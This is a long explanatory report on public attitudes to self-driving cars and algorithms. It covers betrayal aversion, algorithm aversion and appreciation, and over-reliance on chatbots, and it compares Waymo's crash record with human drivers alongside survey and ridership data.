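People often say they dislike self-driving cars because they would lose control. This is a natural explanation when the alternative is driving themselves, but it works less well for the taxi experiments, where the passenger isn't steering in either case. The passenger might instead miss having some influence over the driver, who can slow down or stop when asked and has a strong personal interest in avoiding a crash.

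Shariff and colleagues cite reviews of research that found people trust an algorithm less when they feel less in control of its decisions. In forecasting experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers even slightly. This gives the finding some support, though adjusting a forecast is very different from controlling a moving car.

The 30-activity study doesn't support a simple link between control and perceived risk either. After accounting for the other eight characteristics, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people rated more controllable activities as riskier. That estimate is fragile because the study had only 30 activities and nine overlapping characteristics, but it is a reason for caution about assuming that control always makes a risk seem smaller.

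A direct test would offer people robotaxis with the same safety record, some with an emergency stop button and some without, and ask how safe each would have to be. To separate real control from the feeling of control, some passengers could get a button that only sends a request to the car. None of the taxi experiments by Liu or Shariff varied control this way.

### Betrayal by a safety device

People react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff showed this in 2003 in a series of experiments that Shariff and colleagues describe. Participants awarded larger punitive damages to victims of a fire when a smoke alarm had caused it than when a refrigerator had.

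This reaction can lead people to choose the more dangerous option. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, even though the total chance of a bad outcome was about half as large with the second vaccine. In another experiment, described in ABA Journal's *‘Betrayal Effect’ Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds*, most people choosing between two cars avoided the one whose air bag was more likely to save them but had a tiny chance of killing them.

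The same aversion may affect real vaccination decisions, although the evidence comes from hypothetical choices. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) reports an experiment with 888 US residents in March 2021, early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign. More than a third showed betrayal aversion, and acceptance of a vaccine fell by 8% to 26%, depending on the kind of betrayal.

Shariff and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with self-driving cars. Companies have promoted the cars as a way to save lives, so a fatal crash may feel like a broken promise. If so, advertising the cars' safety could make people less tolerant of their crashes. Researchers could test this by describing the same car to one group as a safety improvement and to another as a convenience, then telling both about the same crash.

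It isn't obvious that a machine can betray anyone, though. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you*, a laboratory study, found evidence that people avoid some risks partly because another person might betray them, not only because they might lose. This betrayal aversion should make people more worried about human drivers if they think of a self-driving car as more like the weather than a person, but more worried about the car if they think of it as the product of a company that promised to protect them. The vaccine and air-bag experiments fit the second possibility better, but they didn't involve a choice between a machine and a human.

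### Who gets the blame

When a human and a machine share control of a car and both make mistakes, people blame the human more, Edmond Awad and colleagues found (*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*). This finding doesn't support the idea that people want machines to make fewer mistakes because they blame machines more harshly for the same mistake.

Other studies have found that people judge machines more harshly. In a 2019 study cited by Liu and colleagues, people rated crashes involving self-driving cars as more severe and less acceptable than equivalent crashes involving conventional cars. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, even in situations that were difficult for the vehicle.

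These findings may be compatible. When a human and a machine both fail, people can blame the human, who was supposed to be supervising, but a robotaxi has no driver to blame. However, people assign blame after a crash, whereas survey respondents set a safety standard before one happens. None of these studies shows that the people who blame machines most also demand the most safety from them.

The absence of a responsible human might matter even if nobody blames the machine. In the Danish experiment on medical AI, people cared much more about having a physician responsible for decisions than about further improvements in performance. Some passengers may likewise want a human to be responsible for their safety.

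### Mistakes, doubts and values

Some reasons for demanding more from machines depend on factual mistakes, some on reasonable doubts about the safety figures, and others on people's values. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would change a person's mind. Correct information should remove a mistake, and better evidence should remove a doubt, but someone may keep a value after accepting all the facts.

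Overrating one's own driving is usually a mistake, and news coverage can lead people to make others. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (2017), by the team behind the American surveys, argues that people overestimate risks that come easily to mind. Every major news organization covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016, but none of the other 40,200 or so US road deaths that year got the same attention. *Risk within reason* argues more broadly that society often gives too much weight to unlikely but memorable dangers and to the hard-to-estimate risks of new technologies.

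People who became more worried about self-driving cars after an early crash may have been reacting rationally. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. Self-driving test fleets had covered far fewer miles than that when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, so that death was meaningful evidence about the technology's safety.

There were also good reasons to doubt the industry's promises. According to Shariff and colleagues, the common claim that self-driving cars would prevent up to 94% of road deaths assumed that the cars would prevent every death whose immediate cause was human error and would not cause any new kinds of crash. They add that confirming a safety advantage could take billions of miles of driving. Passengers also can't see how the car makes its decisions, so they can't easily check the claims themselves.

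Doubts like these can lead people to demand that machines be much safer than humans, even if they don't dislike machines. Suppose a company says its car is safer than the average human driver, but a customer thinks there is a 20% chance that the claim is wrong and the car crashes three times as often. That chance adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 of the average driver's crash rate to the rate the customer expects. The customer would expect the car to match the average driver only if the company claimed it was twice as safe, since the remaining 80% chance would then add 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.4.

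If the customer thought there was a 28% chance that the claim was wrong, the required multiple would be about 4.5, close to the figure from China and Korea. If they put the chance at one third or more, no claim would be enough. Some of the people who say they would never ride in a self-driving car may therefore be persuadable, but only by evidence that makes the company's claims more believable.

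It is harder to decide whether betrayal aversion is a mistake or a value. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has treated it as a mental shortcut that can cause errors in moral judgment. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) disagreed in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*. Someone might accept a slightly higher chance of dying to avoid being killed by a device they bought for protection, just as someone might care whether a death was an accident or a murder.

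Later experiments make it harder to see this preference as a settled value. *Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011) found that betrayal aversion weakened when people saw visual representations of the risk, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the numbers. It also weakened when people saw positive images or chose for someone else. Positive images add no information about the risk, so a considered objection to betrayal shouldn't depend on them.

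Wanting a human to be responsible, or wanting a say in which risks one faces, is easier to defend as a value, because even a perfect safety record wouldn't give a passenger someone to hold responsible or give a pedestrian any choice about robotaxis on the street. Even if people hold these values, it doesn't follow that regulators should give them weight.

Nobody has measured how much of the extra safety people demand comes from each source. Researchers could ask people for their threshold, correct their beliefs about human crash rates, and ask again. They could then show them a long, independently checked safety record and ask a third time. A randomly assigned comparison group would answer the same questions without the new information, to show how much answers change just because people are asked again. Any extra demand that remained after both steps would be more likely to reflect fear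 or values than mistakes or doubts.

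## Does algorithm aversion mean people will reject a better machine?

People don't generally reject a machine just because it is a machine. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's even when the algorithm does as well or better. In experiments, this preference appears most clearly after people have seen the algorithm make mistakes, but even then many choose the algorithm. People who haven't seen an algorithm fail often prefer its judgment to another person's, and in recent studies people accepted many wrong answers from chatbots. But this research seldom measures how much better a machine must be before people switch to it.

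### Betting on a person or a model

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the standard experiment. In the first of its five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They used eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well real past students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

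In a practice stage, some participants made 15 predictions and learned the right answers, some saw how the model did, some did both, and some skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more predictions. Each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1.

Betting on the model earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on people's own forecasts. But participants who had seen both perform were less likely to bet on the model than those who had never seen it perform. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both perform saw the model do better, so seeing it lose doesn't explain their reluctance.

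Three of the other studies tested the same effect with a different task or a different human rival. The last column of the table shows how strongly seeing both the model and the human perform was associated with not choosing the model, from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect association). These values were calculated from the published test statistics.

| Task | Choice | Human error ÷ model error | Strength of effect |
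|---|---|---|---|
| students' success (361 people) | model or oneself | 1.15 | 0.38 |
| students' success (354 people) | model or another person | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| ranking states by air passengers (410 people) | model or oneself | 1.97 | 0.12 |
| ranking states by air passengers (1,036 people) | model or oneself | 1.90 | 0.15 |

The effect was weaker in the airline task, where the model's advantage was much larger. We would expect this if people respond to accuracy, but the airline studies also recruited different people and paid them differently.

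People seem to lose faith in a model faster than in a person. In all four studies, seeing the model make mistakes lowered participants' confidence in it. Their confidence in the human fell in only one study after they saw the human's mistakes, even though those mistakes were larger. Participants who were equally confident in both mostly bet on the human.

Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but people averaged 2. If people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, its ordinary mistakes will disappoint them even when a person would make more.

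The word "aversion" can also make the effect sound larger than it was. Among people in that study who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform. Seeing its mistakes put some people off, but 55% of those who had seen it perform still bet on it.

### Letting people adjust the answer

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), a follow-up by the same team, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its answers. Dietvorst and colleagues told 288 people that a model for predicting students' math results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The share who chose the model over their own predictions was 32% when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, and 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

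How much people could adjust the model's predictions hardly affected whether they chose it. In an online study of 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was 2. People also adjusted the predictions less than they were allowed to. Those allowed 2 percentiles moved them by an average of 1.3, a small change for a model that is typically off by 17.5. Groups that could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used it.

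The low figures for the fixed model don't show that people knowingly rejected a better method. The researchers told them how far off the model was but not how far off they were likely to be themselves. Someone who expected to miss by only 10 percentiles had good reason to refuse the model.

### People who preferred the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite of algorithm aversion, with people preferring an algorithm's advice to other people's. The researchers asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. Half read that the estimate came from other people, and half that it came from an algorithm.

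The researchers measured how far each person moved from their first guess toward the advice. On average, people moved 45% of the distance when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's and 30% when the same number was labeled as other people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second.

The difference has a Cohen's *d* of 0.42, a small to medium effect. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. People also gave more weight to advice from algorithms than from other people when predicting hit songs (37% against 21%) and whether two strangers would like each other (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for the strangers, and on average the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 points more weight than algorithmic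 advice.

These results conflict less with the Dietvorst team's than they seem to, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Participants in the Dietvorst studies who had seen no results either preferred the model or had no clear preference. When Logg and colleagues repeated this part of the airline experiment with 403 people, 88% preferred to have their pay depend on the model rather than on another participant, and 66% chose the model over themselves.

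In most of the Logg experiments, however, people were taking advice, and they could ignore the algorithm or move only partway toward its answer. A robotaxi passenger who distrusts the car can't combine its driving decisions with their own in this way.

### Which differences matter most

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people prefer algorithms in some studies and humans in others. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, is the best place to compare them. The average effect was a *d* of −0.21, where negative values mean a less favorable response to AI. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person judging a human would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person judging an AI about 56% of the time.

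The table shows the average effect under different conditions, from the meta-analysis's results file, *Descriptive Statistics*. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the two averages.

| Feature of the study | Average effect (*d*) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts with extensive autonomy / limited autonomy | −0.28 / −0.05 | below 0.001 |
| human rival is an expert / not an expert | −0.27 / 0.01 | 0.012 |
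| AI ignores / recognizes what is unique about the person | −0.24 / −0.13 | 0.19 |
| task is subjective / objective | −0.26 / −0.19 | 0.37 |

People were averse to AI when the alternative was a human expert, but on average had no preference when it was an ordinary person. This difference helps explain the Logg results, since those participants mostly compared the algorithm with other members of the public. A patient choosing between an AI and a specialist may therefore show more aversion than a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary driver.

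The evidence that aversion depends on the kind of task is weaker. Noah Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that aversion is greater for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight, according to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). The difference in the meta-analysis is in the same direction, but it is small and could easily be due to chance. Logg's participants favored the algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction, a highly subjective task.

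Chiara Longoni and colleagues argued in 2019 that patients resist medical AI because they think it will overlook what is unique about them. Aversion was about half as large when the AI took account of the person's individuality, but again the difference wasn't statistically significant.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another large meta-analysis, also supports this idea. It combined 442 results from 82,078 people. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't need personalization (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, the business school of one of the researchers, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales and estimating when a painting was made.

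Coders, not the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how much personalization each task needed. The second result also combines tasks where AI seemed less capable with tasks that needed personalization, so the two averages can't show how much each condition matters.

Some apparent aversion to algorithms is really a preference for one's own judgment. *Advice taking in medical decision making* describes people's tendency to give their own judgment more weight than anyone's advice as one of the most consistent findings in research on advice. Experts can be especially resistant to advice. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals heavily discounted advice from both humans and algorithms, and their forecasts with algorithmic advice were less accurate than the public's.

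Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed in 2020 that people prefer a method with some chance of a nearly perfect answer, even if it is worse on average, because each additional point of error bothers them less than the one before. Suppose a model always misses by 10 points, while a person misses by 1 half the time and by 25 the other half. The person's average error is 13, so the model is better on average. But if the displeasure an error causes is equal to its square root, the model causes about 3.2 units of displeasure each time and the person causes 3.0 on average, so the person feels like the better choice.

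This explanation is incomplete. In the largest 2015 study, participants on average thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, whether or not they had seen it perform. The explanation also fits forecasting better than driving, because nearly every taxi ride ends without a crash, whether a person or a machine is driving.

### Has aversion shrunk?

Aversion has weakened on average. In the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, the average effect was −0.42 for studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for later ones. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and also found a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI. The two reviews probably include many of the same experiments, so they aren't fully independent.

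People's opinions of AI's competence improved more than their feelings about it or their willingness to use it. In the newest group of studies, the effect on judgments of performance and competence was essentially zero (0.02), while the effects on feelings (−0.17) and behavior (−0.19) were still negative. This fits the Korean taxi experiments, in which people trusted a much safer self-driving taxi but were still afraid of it.

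The apparent change over time may be partly due to researchers studying different products and tasks in later experiments. The newest studies in this meta-analysis date from 2023, so it provides little evidence about today's AI agents. Li and colleagues call for more research on AI that acts with some independence. They cite a 2024 finding that people who see AI as an agent hold it to higher standards of trust.

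The average effect for transport is more negative, at −0.80, but it comes from only seven results, and the true effect could be much closer to zero. The two largest meta-analyses disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was strongest for robots (−0.83, from 13 results), while *AI aversion or appreciation?* found that the preference for AI was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body. A self-driving car is a kind of robot, so it would be unwise to use either average to predict how people will react to one.

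Even the overall average is a poor guide to any particular case. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −1.20 (strong aversion) to 0.78 (strong appreciation).

### Following AI when it is wrong

While average aversion was shrinking, researchers became more concerned about over-reliance, which *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI predictions. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which was secretly programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026).

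People accepted a chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept the faulty reasoning.

In the third experiment described in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants received a small bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Because they received both the bonus and the feedback, we can't tell which helped more. But the feedback showed them when the chatbot was wrong, much as Dietvorst's participants saw the model's mistakes. Losing confidence after seeing an error helps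 people if the machine is often wrong, but leads to worse decisions if it is better than they are.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Merely having access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people asked for the advice less often and answered more accurately.

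The same people can rely on AI too much and too little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice. At most 64% of their final answers could have been right, but they would have scored 75% by always agreeing with the AI. More detailed displays of the AI's advice didn't help them tell when it was wrong.

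Experiments like these make it hard to treat aversion as the public's general attitude to AI. Someone may demand near perfection from a machine in a survey and then accept a chatbot's answer without checking it. But the experiments don't show that people now prefer AI to humans, since people might accept a confident person's wrong answers just as readily.

### From aversion to a switching point

To turn aversion into a safety threshold, we need to know the ratio of human to machine error at which people switch to the machine. We can't get it from the 2015 experiments, because the human error was never more than about twice the model's. Dietvorst and his colleagues wrote that some larger advantage would presumably persuade people to use the algorithm, but they didn't think the question was urgent because algorithms rarely beat human forecasters by more than that. The question matters a great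 deal for self-driving cars, where the claimed safety ratios run from about 5 to 17.

The meta-analyses don't show whether people would reject a machine that is many times better than a human. Only 35 of the 440 results collected by Zehnle and colleagues came from studies in which the AI was better than the human. The average effect in those studies was −0.11, too small to distinguish from no aversion. This is some evidence against the idea that people reject better machines, but it groups machines that were slightly better with machines that were many times better. In their American survey, Shariff and colleagues asked about many levels of safety, but they didn't ask anyone to choose between a human driver and a self-driving car.

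Suppose researchers run an experiment in three imaginary towns. Residents choose between a human-driven taxi and a robotaxi at the same price, and randomly assigned groups see different safety ratios. The table shows the share who choose the robotaxi.

| Robotaxi's safety ratio | Town A | Town B | Town C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 65% | 45% | 43% |
| 8 | 80% | 50% | 44% |

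An experiment that tested only equally safe taxis would find the same aversion in all three towns. But half the residents choose the robotaxi at a ratio of 2 in Town A and 8 in Town B. In Town C, support seems to level off before reaching half, so no ratio may be high enough to persuade half the residents.

If *s* percent of people choose the machine at equal safety, and support rises by *g* percentage points each time its safety doubles, the switching ratio is 2 raised to the power (50 − *s*)/*g*. When *s* is 35, the ratio is 2 if *g* is 15, 8 if *g* is 5, and about 180 if *g* is 2. Most studies of algorithm aversion provide some evidence about *s* but almost none about *g*.

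The experiment would need a fairly large sample. With 400 people at each ratio, each percentage has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the switching ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.5 in Town A, and from about 4 to 16 in Town B, where support rises slowly. Combining the answers at all four ratios would narrow both ranges.

Researchers would also need a comparison without a machine. They could ask another group to choose between a familiar taxi company and a new one with safer human drivers. If half of them switched only when the new drivers were 1.5 times as safe, some of the extra safety people wanted from robotaxis would reflect caution about anything new. Dividing Town B's ratio of 8 by 1.5 would leave a ratio of about 5.3 attributable to automation itself.

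Finally, some groups should see the robotaxi make mistakes before they choose, because aversion is most likely to appear then. Suppose reports of a crash lowered support by 15 points at every safety ratio. The switching ratio would rise from 2 to 4 in Town A, but from 8 to 64 in Town B.

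## Do people act on the numbers they give?

Waymo's cars have about a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, yet most Americans and Britons say they would be uneasy riding in one. Their unease doesn't necessarily mean they want more safety than the cars provide, because very few of them believe driverless cars are safer than human drivers. A minority still takes more than half a million paid rides a week, often at higher fares than a human driver would charge.

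### How safe the robotaxis have been

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's driverless cars drove between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four urban areas. It excludes freeways, where the driverless cars didn't yet operate.

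Deciding which crashes to count was difficult. Companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers report far less. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 64 of the 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars on public roads.

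| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Safety ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.28 | 4.06 | 3.2 (2.5 to 4.0) |
| no injury | 0.86 | 2.35 | 2.7 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 5.3 (3.1 to 9.1) |
| fatal | 0 | 0.02 | unknown |

Waymo's ratio of 5.3 for injuries exceeds the average ratios Liu's team calculated from its surveys, 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea. Its ratio of 2.7 for property damage is below the average of 3.5 in both surveys.

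Waymo also fails by a wide margin if we use the absolute risks that people called acceptable. Half of the Korean respondents accepted a yearly injury risk from human driving of about one in 11,600. Americans drive roughly 9,600 miles per person a year. At Waymo's rate, that distance would produce one injury crash a year for every 370 people, or for every 740 if each crash involved two of the cars. Even one in 740 is about 15 times the risk that half the Koreans accepted for human driving, and they wanted self-driving cars to be even safer.

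Deaths are too rare to settle anything yet. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 1.1 fatal crashes, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's record of zero is statistically compatible with a fatal crash rate as high as 2.7 times the human one. (How many miles a company would need to prove its cars safer is a question for the discussion of safety bars.)

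Waymo's own figures, which cover more driving, show 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over about 171 million miles to December 2025. That was 35 fewer than expected from its human benchmark, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 38. By September 2026 the claimed reduction was 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). That would raise the safety ratio from 12.5 to 20, but with so few serious crashes, one or two more could change it substantially.

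### Objections to the comparison

Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes happened with nobody in the car, which left fewer people to hurt. The severity of another seven is unknown. Counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes for both Waymo and human drivers lowers the injury ratio from 5.3 to 4.0. If crashes of empty cars had also injured someone as often as crashes of occupied cars, the ratio would fall to about 2.9, which is closer to what a passenger needs to know. A city can reasonably count the empty seats as a benefit, although Teoh and colleagues point out that extra traffic from robotaxis could cancel it.

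The roads may also differ. Forty-eight percent of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit, so we can't tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower streets.

Results varied between cities too. The ratio for all crashes was 4.2 in Phoenix and 3.5 in Los Angeles but only 1.5 in San Francisco. Police records in San Francisco probably omit many minor crashes, which may explain the low figure. More than half of the human drivers' recorded crashes there involved an injury, compared with under a third in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, the San Francisco ratio is about 4. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but it had only two crashes.

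Some studies have found that self-driving cars crash more. In 2015 Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan estimated a higher crash rate for early test cars than for conventional ones, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out equal rates. The choice of which crashes to count can reverse the result. If the IIHS researchers had kept all 372 Waymo incidents, they would have found 7.4 crashes per million miles, almost twice the human rate, because the police records used for the human rate include few minor bumps.

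In 2024 Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding found that automated vehicles did better than human drivers in most situations but were about five times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. They had crash records but didn't know how many miles the cars drove in each situation, so heavy use at dusk could produce the same pattern. The IIHS data are also inconclusive about cyclists. Waymo vehicles collided with them 1.2 times as often per mile as human drivers did, but this figure is based on three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.7 times the human one.

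Others accept the numbers but reject the human baseline. The IIHS researchers themselves say that beating it doesn't make a fleet "safe", since the human record includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that cities should compare robotaxis with public transit, and cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. It adds that crash counts leave out robotaxis that block emergency vehicles, pass school buses or park in bike lanes. These are fair objections to treating Waymo's safety ratio as the whole case for deployment, though they don't lower the ratio itself.

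### Most people don't believe the record

Most people don't think driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills tens of thousands a year (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). His complaint assumes that people know the cars are safer and reject them anyway.

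In the May 2026 YouGov poll of US adults, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in than a driverless car, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer. When asked about the safety of a pedestrian at a crosswalk, 61% favored the average driver and 11% the driverless car. More people expected widespread use of driverless cars to increase road deaths and injuries (34%) than to reduce them (21%).

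Someone who thinks driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers will refuse to ride in one, whether they want a car twice as safe as a human driver or 100 times as safe. A poll that records the refusal therefore doesn't reveal their threshold. To test whether people keep to a stated threshold, researchers would first have to find people who believe that robotaxis have met it.

Londoners seem to be in a similar position. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, published in November 2026, found that most feel uncomfortable with the cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, which implies that many don't think they are yet. The Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a June poll of 1,053 Londoners, found that 42% opposed robotaxis in the city, 29% favored them, and 29% said they were likely to use one. The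 most common concern, chosen by 48%, was how the vehicle would respond to unexpected situations, which a national crash rate does little to address.

Britons may be unusually wary of driverless cars. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, 73% of them were uneasy about the cars, making them the most uneasy of the eight nationalities. Safety is only one reason. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reported that Britons feared job losses most, and a better crash record would not reduce that fear. A better record could even increase it by making robotaxis spread faster.

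A November 2026 poll found Toronto residents willing to let Waymo test its cars only if a human driver stayed behind the wheel (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*).

In the American Automobile Association's (AAA) yearly survey, acceptance has not risen steadily as the cars have improved. The share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car was 15% in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book. The 2025 survey had 888 respondents, so the latest rise is barely larger than sampling error. About six in ten drivers were still afraid to ride in a self-driving car (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*), and 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. The 2025 respondents answered before the IIHS study appeared, although Waymo had already published favorable figures of its own.

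### Half a million rides a week

Ridership has grown much faster than trust. Waymo passed 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. The forecasting company FutureSearch noted that Waymo was still saying "over half a million" in November 2026. Demand may still have been growing, because companies choose when to announce new figures. By then Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities, according to the investment-research firm Sacra, which works out to roughly 18 trips per vehicle a day.

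Many of these riders have paid extra. In spring 2025 the price-comparison app Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43 on average, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. The Waymo cost more than an Uber even with a 20% tip for the Uber driver. By the end of 2025 Obi estimated the premium at about 13% over Uber and 27% over Lyft.

By contrast, 85% of the 1,000 British adults YouGov surveyed in October 2025 said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price and convenience. The two results would be compatible even if they came from the same country, because a fleet of 4,000 cars needs only a small group of enthusiasts to fill it at a high price. The fares reflect what those riders will pay, not the preferences of people who still call an Uber.

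Surveys in early 2026 found that only 4% to about 7% of US adults had ridden in a driverless car. The highest figure comes from a survey of 8,567 people by Batur and Pendyala of Arizona State University. In the Pew survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of people who had never ridden in one.

Self-selection could explain that entire gap, because the comfortable riders may all have felt that way before their first trip. In Pew's survey they are only 2% of all adults, while 7% of all adults are extremely or very comfortable.

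When a robotaxi company opens in a new city and admits people gradually, a fairer comparison is between those with access and those still on the waiting list, because both groups have asked to ride. If the company admitted people in random order, any difference between the groups' comfort with robotaxis after a few weeks would be an effect of access.

Even if riding does make people more comfortable, they can't learn much about safety from it. At the rates in the IIHS study, the chance of an injury crash on a five-mile trip is about 1 in 700,000 in a Waymo and 1 in 134,000 with a human driver. Someone who took one such trip every day for ten years would probably never have an injury crash in either case, since the chance would be 0.5% in the Waymo and 2.7% with human drivers. Riders can learn whether the car brakes smoothly, whether it keeps its distance and whether the ride feels calm, but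 these impressions would be just as reassuring in a car that was five times more dangerous.

### After a crash

In AAA's survey, the share of American drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% the following spring, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and another crash killed a Tesla driver (Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*). The timing suggests that the crashes caused the rise, but fear can also jump for other reasons. According to Automotive Fleet, the share rose even more between 2022 and 2023, from 55% to 68%. That rise came months before the best-known robotaxi crash of 2023.

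In that crash, in October 2023, a robotaxi from General Motors' company Cruise dragged a woman whom a human driver had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programs. People also had reason to distrust Cruise because it had failed to report the crash fully to federal regulators. The IIHS researchers didn't have enough mileage data from Cruise to compare its crash rate with human drivers'.

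In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle, that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Federal investigators opened an inquiry.

If the crash frightened the public, the effect had faded by spring. YouGov found in September 2025 that 25% of Americans would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car and 23% as a pedestrian in a city with such cars. In May 2026 the figures were 29% and 27%. These increases are about the size of the margin of error, so they are best read as no change. A drop that lasted a few weeks could have begun and ended between the two polls.

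Riders didn't abandon Waymo either. Its reported weekly rides rose from more than 400,000 in early February to 500,000 in late March. But it also started service in four more cities in February, so ridership in the older ones might have fallen even as the total rose.

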